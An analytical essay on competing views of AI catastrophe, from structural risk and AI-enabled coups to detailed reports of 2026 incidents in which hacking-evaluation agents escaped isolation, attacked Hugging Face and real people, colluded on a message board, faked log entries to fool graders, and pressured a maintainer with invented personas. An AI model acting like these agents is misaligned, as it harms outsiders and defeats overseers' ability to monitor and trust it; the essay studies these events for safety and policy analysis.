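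In biosecurity, AI may make it easier to find out how to build a weapon, but an attacker still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment and learn skills that nobody has written down. Society can add obstacles at each step. Firms that make synthetic DNA can screen orders better, governments can track dangerous materials, and trusted experts can look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These defences would also work against attackers who don't use AI. But they would have to be more reliable than the spam filters that block phishing emails, because a pathogen can spread after it is released.

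### Derek Thompson's split and the three marks

The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts the economic half of the framework. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, who had seemed easy to automate. But he concludes that AI is abnormal when it comes to safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he thinks AI acquires dangerous abilities its own developers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulations that stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

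The two positions are compatible. AI's effect on jobs depends on millions of employers, most of whom are slow to act, while its effect on safety may depend on a single attacker or laboratory that acts quickly.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay in reply. Thompson had left "extraordinary" vague, so they gave three marks by which to recognise such an intervention:

1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that somebody anticipates rather than harms that have occurred.
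2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider export controls on chips modest, and voluntary testing before release more modest than most proposals. They would be much more wary of requiring a licence for every new model or banning open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Both policies are examples of what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who may obtain powerful AI, which they think would weaken resilience.

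History also gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a back door into private messages and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that terrorists' use of dynamite led to wider FBI surveillance, which the public accepted. Nuclear weapons have justified even stricter controls, which were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no such physical bottleneck, whereas Scher and colleagues based their draft treaty on the belief that advanced chips are one.

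Judged by the three marks, that treaty is plainly precautionary, but it would not bypass normal government if legislatures debated and ratified it. Whether it meets the second mark depends on what one fears. If the danger is a criminal who misuses a model, restricting the developer burdens someone who did nothing wrong, but if the danger is the model itself, the developer is the person most directly responsible. The marks are therefore less neutral than they look, because applying the second requires a view on where the danger lies.

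Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments have neglected resilience, despite its usefulness, because it is hard to carry out. It requires passing laws, finding money, getting agencies to work together, building warning systems and getting information to thousands of local bodies, and the US federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at this. Decades of added procedures and veto points have made it slow. Even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, where both camps agree, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action by May 2026. A presidential order is quicker and puts the burden on the companies, which many people find satisfying. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience now, events will force them into harsher, less effective measures.

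"AI as Normal Technology" argues that society can let AI capabilities spread because its institutions will adapt, but it also admits that government, the most important of those institutions, adapts badly. That admission is to the paper's credit, but it reveals the weakest point in the plan. A worldwide halt would also need competent governments, with inspectors in data centres for decades. But it would depend mainly on a few agencies watching a few chipmakers, whereas resilience depends on every hospital, school and power company adapting.

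## Views that put catastrophe in institutions as well as machines

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that institutions will adapt badly to AI, but they expect the result to be inequality and poor government, not the end of civilisation. Other writers have a similar worry but take catastrophe about as seriously as MIRI does. Most of the disasters they describe could happen without an AI turning against its makers.

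### Harm with no fault and no villain

In 2019, people who worried about AI mostly had accidents or misuse in mind. In an accident, a system does something its makers never intended, and in misuse, somebody uses the system to do wrong. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this left out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives and surroundings that shape people's decisions.

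Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A country that could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate has little to fear from waiting. But if AI makes its rival much better at combing through sensor data, the rival may be able to find submarines and missile launchers that used to be safely hidden. In a crisis, the country's leaders may then fear that they will lose their weapons if they hesitate, and feel pressure to escalate first, even if they only want to defend themselves. A war could start this way even though the AI works as intended and nobody wants one, and the fighting might not involve any AI.

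Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They compare it to an account of the First World War that historians still dispute. In that account, the trains ran as their designers intended, but Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

A guard might stop a misuser, and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but replacing any one person with a better one leaves structural risk roughly unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

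Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical failure. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and their new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the whole unit.

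The Uber crash also shows a weakness in the "structural" category. The crash was an accident, but it also had structural causes, as most accidents probably do. Asking what structural causes a disaster had is therefore more useful than classifying it as structural.

Neither the honest governments of case A nor the obedient AI of case B would rule out a nuclear war, because no authority above the two countries can change the incentives for both at once. Legislatures and courts can change incentives within a country, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe think regulators often lack the money and skill. Changing them between countries takes a treaty, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, as a sign that rivals sometimes agree on one.

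### Gradual disempowerment

Could people lose power to AI without a war or a takeover? Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues, including David Krueger, who campaigns for the indefinite moratorium, think so. Their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) goes roughly like this:

1. States, markets and culture serve people partly because they need them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.
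2. This need gives ordinary people bargaining power that doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill. Workers can strike, for example, and soldiers can refuse to fire.
3. AI becomes cheaper or better at what people contribute. Organisations that replace people do better than those that don't, so the replacement continues even if nobody wants the overall result.
4. As the need fades, so does the pressure to treat people well. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has little incentive to represent them.
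5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. The same state can use AI to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for them to organise and resist.
6. In the end people can't win their influence back. Keeping billions of humans alive and well takes a lot of resources, and a civilisation that doesn't need them might stop providing those, so extinction is a plausible outcome.

Rentier states, whose governments are funded mainly by oil or mineral revenue, are a precedent for step 4. Rulers who don't need tax revenue can often ignore their citizens' opinions. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, so citizens don't automatically lose their influence.

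Butterick made a similar argument about democracy and jobs, but in his version the owners of capital end up with the power. Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners could lose it. They also think that getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss of power, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Several readers who discussed *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong doubted that people would lose control if they had obedient AI. Someone with a well-aligned assistant could ask it what was going to happen and, if the answer was bad, what to do about it. The assistant might also help people invent new ways to coordinate. One reader couldn't see how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, since companies run by AI would still pay their profits to human owners. The same reader asked what would stop a politician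 from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built "gold statues in favor of AI gods".

Kulveit and his co-authors answer that much of the AI will work for organisations rather than individuals. A ministry's AI will serve the ministry, whose interests already differ from those of the people who work there or vote for the government. Owning shares may also protect people less than it seems to, because shares have value only while a state enforces property rights. Someone who can still work will probably be all right after losing their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension may not be, and in this future nearly everyone, like the pensioner, is unable to fall back on work.

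Good advice also doesn't help people who don't want to take it. A commenter in the same discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't create the wisdom they lack. For example, a president who badly wants to win an arms race could get a perfectly obedient AI to help win it.

Both sides often use the British monarchy as a comparison. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it, and people might one day own the AI economy in much the same sense. But British kings lost their power partly through force. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings therefore had good reason to give in to Parliament's requests. This history looks more like a conventional AI takeover than a gradual loss of power.

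The objection seems strong against the claim that all humans lose power and much weaker against the claim that most of them do. A small group of owners with excellent AI advisers would notice that they were losing control and would have every reason to stop it, but less reason to protect everyone else's control. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, holds something like this view. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that gradual catastrophes are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

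A LessWrong commenter put the chance of gradual disempowerment at around 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10%. The 40% includes extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, which Davidson counts separately, so the commenter and Davidson may disagree more about terms than about what will happen.

Gradual disempowerment belongs mainly to case B. Obedient AI speeds it up, because employers won't replace staff with machines that ignore instructions. The honest and competent governments of case A would have a better chance of noticing the problem, but a government that kept people in work for the people's own sake would still have to compete with governments that didn't.

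### AI-enabled coups

Davidson is more worried about a faster route, in which a small group, or even one person, uses AI to seize control of a state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how this could happen in *AI-enabled coups*, and they think it could happen in an established democracy.

The argument of *AI-enabled coups* begins with the fact that even dictators need other people. An army needs soldiers and a government needs civil servants, so somebody who wants to seize power has to persuade a great many people to go along, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could do most of that work instead. Davidson and colleagues think the likeliest plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They describe three ways for a plotter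 to go about it:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to that person.
- Somebody who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty. The army would buy what looked like an ordinary product, and the product would behave like one until its real master needed it.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain more and more power until they were able to stage a coup.

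In all three, alignment to the operator is part of the danger. An AI that carries out every order is a better accomplice than any human soldier, because it has no conscience or family and won't change its mind in front of a crowd. A safer system would refuse some orders, but people would then have to trust its judgement about which ones to refuse. A doomer would also point out that an AI able to refuse its commander might refuse to let anyone switch it off.

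Most of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose would put more people back into the process. They say AI projects should make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups so that no clique has sole access. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, watch the frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt all of them instead of one.

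The audit is probably the weakest of these measures. Checking a system for a hidden loyalty to an executive is almost the same task as checking it for a hidden goal of its own, and nobody can yet do either reliably. People who fear coups therefore need much of the research that doomers want, even though they see humans as the threat. Sharing access and using several suppliers don't depend on that research, so governments could start on both now.

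Coups are the clearest example of case B, because in case A the leaders are honest and nobody plots one. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter remarked that a successful coup of this kind would be evidence that alignment works, because the AI would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who asked for it.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Coups and takeovers fit the philosopher Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is by its nature "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that catastrophe can also come about gradually. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a shock that it might once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem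 minor add up to a significant total.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each with limited effects |
| How it spreads | The superintelligence can reach nearly every part of society | Problems spread within particular clusters, such as finance or the media, and then make each other worse |
| How it develops | Fast and in one direction | Slowly, with partial recoveries |
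| What Kasirzadeh would do about it | Central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear nonproliferation | A network of watchdogs for different sectors, which share data as financial regulators do |

Her example is a story set in 2040 she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fake videos have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Attackers then use AI to bring down power grids on three continents.

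The blackouts crash financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to believe anyone who tries to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more mistakes. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but the world largely recovered, so it is poor evidence for the "unrecoverable" collapse in her hypothesis. That claim needs more support than one story can give it, and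 she calls for simulations to test the idea. She also offers a weaker version, in which the accumulated damage is catastrophic but not existential, and this is much easier to believe.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, argues that both accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. The assumption seems more plausible for gradual disempowerment, in which the economy may be thriving, than for Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in which world trade has split into rival blocs. Advanced AI depends on electricity and on chips from a worldwide supply chain, so a collapsing society might lose the ability to run the systems harming it. That might limit the damage but wouldn't undo it.

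If Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is correct, it removes a distinction that many people draw between two kinds of critic. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, and that he didn't consider Gebru's "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks that surveillance and disinformation could be existentially serious in combination, although she doesn't say this of every social harm. Her accumulative story belongs mostly to case B, because the AI in it largely obeys somebody, such as a government, a trading firm or a criminal. Her decisive story is the same as the doomers' and can happen in case A. She thinks regulators should prepare for both stories.

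### Amodei's five dangers

Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears nearly everything described so far. He published a 20,000-word essay about it on January 26, 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for the remedies than for the warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they can take ten mental steps for every one of ours. He lists five things that a national security adviser should worry about:

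1. The country might have hostile aims of its own and be able to dominate the world.
2. It might follow instructions, and terrorists might use it to kill on a huge scale.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might be peaceful but so productive that it causes mass unemployment or puts most of the wealth in a few hands.
5. It might change the world so fast that something else goes badly wrong. For example, AI might invent a religion and convert millions of people.

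He goes through the list in order, and at several points he supposes the earlier problems are gone and asks what would still be dangerous. This amounts to the two-case test. The hostile country, which is what the doomers fear, can arise in case A, while terrorists, dictators and mass unemployment belong to case B.

#### What he rejects in "doomerism"

Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. A doomer as defined here need not believe doom is inevitable or think in that way, but Amodei rejects this more modest view too, denying that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". His own P(doom) is high, but not high enough to make doom probable.

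Amodei thinks the usual argument that AI will seek power assumes it pursues a single narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up many humanlike personas from human writing, and that later training selects among them. This gives him some hope but also worries him, because a persona can go wrong in ways nobody would guess. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, not to cheat in training exercises where cheating was possible. The model cheated anyway and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks this happened because it had come to see itself as a "bad person". The researchers fixed the problem by inviting it to cheat, explaining that this would help them understand the exercises.

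The experiment supports both sides. The researchers found an easy fix for the problem. But few people would have predicted either the problem or the fix, and developers can't count on finding every such problem before a model is powerful enough to do serious harm. Amodei accepts this, and also admits that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's tests as tests.

Amodei says that people who don't build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily neat theories turn out to be wrong. That may be true, but Hubinger and Marks, who work on AI every day at his own company, both warned in September that alignment for superintelligence is unsolved. Amodei also thought it feasible to train Claude during 2026 to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out its values. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed that summer suggest he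 was too optimistic.

#### The human dangers on his list

Amodei argues that mass killing has been rare partly because the people able to do it seldom want to. Someone who could release a plague is usually a trained biologist with a career to lose. AI could give a disturbed loner the abilities of a PhD virologist. Biology worries him most because a disease spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise. The safeguards outside AI aren't reassuring either. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

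He agrees with much of the account of seizing power in *AI-enabled coups*. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits on what they will do. He fears a future with too few "fingers on the button", in which a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that discussing AI companies is awkward for him. He ranks them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, whereas Davidson and colleagues put the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters. An outsider may find their view more convincing, since the people who train the models could most easily plant secret loyalties in them.

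Amodei shares the concern that democracy may fail once the economy no longer needs ordinary people, and he worries that this is already starting. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, which would be around $600 billion today. Elon Musk had about $700 billion when Amodei wrote, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived.

Amodei stresses that reducing one of these dangers can worsen another. Building AI carefully takes time, but he doesn't want democracies to fall behind autocracies, and the tools that would help democracies win could also help their leaders become tyrants. In the essay he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he has since called for frontier development to slow down. He proposed denying China advanced chips to give democracies a few years' lead, which they could use to make AI safer. He also wanted laws requiring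 AI companies to disclose their safety practices and the problems they find, and stricter rules if evidence of the risks grew stronger.

The value of this plan depends on how likely each danger is. If misalignment is a moderate risk that a few careful years would greatly reduce, a lead over China is very valuable. If MIRI is right that the problem might take generations to solve, a lead of a few years mostly determines which country builds the AI that kills everyone.

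### If nobody can control it

Doomers can make the same objection to every view in which someone misuses an obedient machine, which is that who controls AI matters only if someone can control it. A coup plotter needs an AI that will hand over the country, and a dictator needs drones that keep taking orders. On MIRI's premises, neither could rely on a superintelligence to obey.

Attempting a coup might hasten the loss of control. The commenter who said a successful coup would be a sign of working alignment also thought plotters would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power. Plotters have to trust the AI with the means to take over a country, and they can't easily have other people check what it is doing because the plan is meant to avoid involving them.

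The takeovers described in *AI-enabled coups* don't require superintelligence in MIRI's sense. A system that surpasses human experts at hacking and military planning might be capable enough to overthrow a government but still too weak to overthrow its owner. Gradual disempowerment requires even less capable AI, since machines only have to do most work more cheaply than people. If AI passes through those stages on the way to superintelligence, the disasters that depend on people controlling AI could come first, and a dictator might then decide whether to develop it further.

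The doomers' reply also holds only to the extent that alignment fails. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that expresses great worry about misalignment, accepts that misalignment could bring ruin earlier and more dramatically. It still treats gradual disempowerment as a major part of the problem, because disempowerment threatens the worlds that would otherwise have survived. Anyone who gives those worlds a substantial chance will want to know who is in charge in them.

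## Whether oversight can keep control of advanced AI

Doomers and governance-focused critics differ on whether people can keep control of AI systems whose aims they can't check. Doomers expect oversight to fail as systems become more capable and better at recognising tests. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary controls to hold wherever companies use them, so in their view failures should cluster where somebody left the controls off. Critics such as Stoller predict that companies will skip safeguards that slow them down and face no penalty for it.

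Before 2026, almost all the evidence for testing these predictions came from staged experiments. Within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI systems had attacked real organisations or people during testing.

In every case the testers had given a hacking exercise to AI agents, which are models that work on long tasks by themselves using software tools. The agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The agents write out their reasoning before they act, and most of what investigators know about motives comes from that text. When investigators write that an agent "believed" something, they mean that the belief appeared in its written reasoning. The written reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove what caused the behaviour.

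### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared internal service, and within days they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took some private data.

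OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. The first press reports had said that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, but within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check *how* they got the flag. An AI classifier found an interest in the grader in 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

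OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Any of these agents could have passed by handing in the flag it already had.

Many of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 22% of all the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

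Many of the agents wrote that they recognised they were going too far. One called the attack "outside intended scope", then noted that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and carried on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. One agent that had found access to somebody's email account asked the others whether it could write to the owner of a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

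The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contain faked entries. All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. When the agents reasoned about these fakes, they thought about the imaginary grader, and only rarely and weakly about hiding anything from people. In the clearest exceptions, which were aimed at Hugging Face, agents gave malicious code bland and dishonest descriptions.

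The records behind these findings were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. About 5% of the agents involved also ran on that model. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

#### Two readings of the attack

A doomer would emphasize that the agents identified a limit, wrote it down and went past it because doing so seemed useful. They also gathered general-purpose resources, such as credentials and internet access, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents seemed to her more than halfway to taking over. She thinks one more jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness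 could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and draw later models into it.

That is an extrapolation from one incident, and nobody knows how to measure the distance to a takeover. But it has some factual basis, because agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters between July 13 and July 19.

A governance-focused critic can tell the same story while saying little about what the agents were like. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company believes its present monitors would have alerted its security team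 more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, and OpenAI's alarm went off six days later.

The law had little to do with how the public learned of this. As Platformer points out, OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail. OpenAI also set the dates that the outside researchers could investigate, whereas an airline can't choose which days of flight data a crash investigator sees. It agreed with the researchers on a list of seven questions and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers could not examine whether the safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

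On November 16, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Stoller wants this sort of enforcement from the states, and the lawsuit may establish what an AI company owes to outsiders whom its models attack. But it doesn't settle where the danger lies. A doomer could support it too, because if a model will foreseeably break into another company when nobody restrains it, that is partly due to the model itself.

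### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to check their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days later, and the company found a fourth case in August. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system and Claude could reach the internet.

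- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could see was real and decided that it was a replica of the whole thing. When it eventually realised its mistake, it stopped.
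- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its view. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from particular points in the record, after editing the evidence the model saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did much the same things. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. It calls this "biased reasoning" and lists recklessness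 as the other fault.

The other models did somewhat better. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped, but that looks less reassuring because it usually carried on when researchers reran it.

Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in these cases, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the exercise. The behaviour was much closer to that of an employee who cuts corners than that of a plotter. However, MIRI's argument requires only a system that keeps working towards an outcome and gives too little weight to the people in the way, which is a reasonable description of what Mythos 5 did.

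Governance-focused critics could point out that one contractor made a mistake, that Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that come with its released models, and that Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. Serious cases also seem to have been rare. Anthropic knows of seven runs in which Claude broke into real systems, and it found no others as serious when it later searched 481 million records.

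Its tests of whether other safeguards would have helped gave mixed results. New monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, looking for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of controls includes having a simpler AI watch a more capable one, and this case shows how that can fail without any deliberate deception.

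### The British case and its replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. In late July it was running seven models through a hacking exercise, 122 runs in all, when its security team noticed unusual traffic. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

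In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anthropic found no such attempts to deceive humans in its own cases, and the METR team found them only rarely. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of discovering the problem and has found no resulting harm.

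Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". To see the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents open internet access and asked for the developers' anti-hacking filters to be turned off. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it didn't monitor the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules.

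That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. The people who ran the test, whose job is to assess such risks, wrote that they hadn't anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity.

The remaining innocent explanation was that the agent thought the volunteer was a character in the exercise. AISI tested this by replaying the scenario and telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. So the model could produce the right moral judgement, but the judgement had little effect on its behaviour during the task.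 This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the doomer reading, because accurate information about the target was expected to reduce the attacks but didn't.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. They also stated more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic had the same problem when it rebuilt one of its own cases as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models did so in about 30%, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

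### What each reading explains badly

Some people don't think the incidents need explaining. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collects their arguments that the Hugging Face attack was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, and that the models were copying hacker stories from their training data. The first is hard to believe, because the company accused of the stunt took days to notice the attack and California is now suing it. The other two could be true, but neither would make the attack less of a problem for Hugging Face.

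Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, has a better objection. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he says that the agents were pursuing a task humans had given them, did not set their own goals, could not sustain themselves, and stopped when OpenAI shut them down. He is right, so humanity did not lose control of AI in July. But OpenAI could shut the agents down only after it found out about them.

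#### Facts that trouble the doomers

The agents' behaviour depended heavily on their surroundings. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises its infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A deep and stable drive towards power shouldn't be so easy to suppress. A doomer could answer that a hundredfold reduction isn't enough at this scale. Seven attackers instead of 700 might still have been too many, since a single agent found the credentials that opened the way into Hugging Face.

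The agents also reasoned in readable text and mostly ignored the possibility that humans would read it. A system waiting for its chance to take over would presumably have been more careful.

Some agents gave up on their own tasks, ending their runs early or risking breaking them, so that the others could learn how the grader worked. They accepted the equivalent of being switched off for the sake of what they called the "collective", whereas doomers expect a system to avoid being switched off. The doomers' theory may apply better to the group than to its members, as it does with an ant colony, but few people predicted this. One OpenAI researcher suggested a more mundane explanation, that the company had trained the agents to cooperate in other settings.

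#### Facts that trouble the governance reading

Faulty set-ups explain why the agents were able to attack outsiders, but not why agents that had written down that an attack was out of bounds went ahead anyway. A manager who leaves a bank vault open overnight deserves to lose her job, but most passers-by would still not take the money.

The accidents also happen under different kinds of ownership. AISI is a public body devoted to safety, with no product to sell and no investors. Of the organisations involved, it comes closest to the honest and competent developer of case A, yet the same thing happened there, with a model somebody else had built. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. When organisations with such different incentives have similar accidents, it is natural to suspect a shared cause. This could be the technology,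 or the practice of testing models with the safeguards off, which AISI says was common.

Critics could fairly reply that the technology came out of a commercial race. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that the training then reinforced it. A company in less of a hurry might have looked at the records of that run before July. The misalignment was real, and commercial pressure may have helped to cause it and to keep anyone from noticing it.

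The incidents don't show whether controls work when people use them or will stop working. OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught the attack is encouraging, but the company had improved them using what it learned from the investigation, and an attack that has already been studied is easier to catch than a new one. The isolation of the agents, however, failed while it was in use, even though OpenAI had tested it. The agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about.

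### How fast the overseers have to run

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI that could improve itself was nowhere close. If they were right, people would have years to fix problems like these before much more capable systems arrived.

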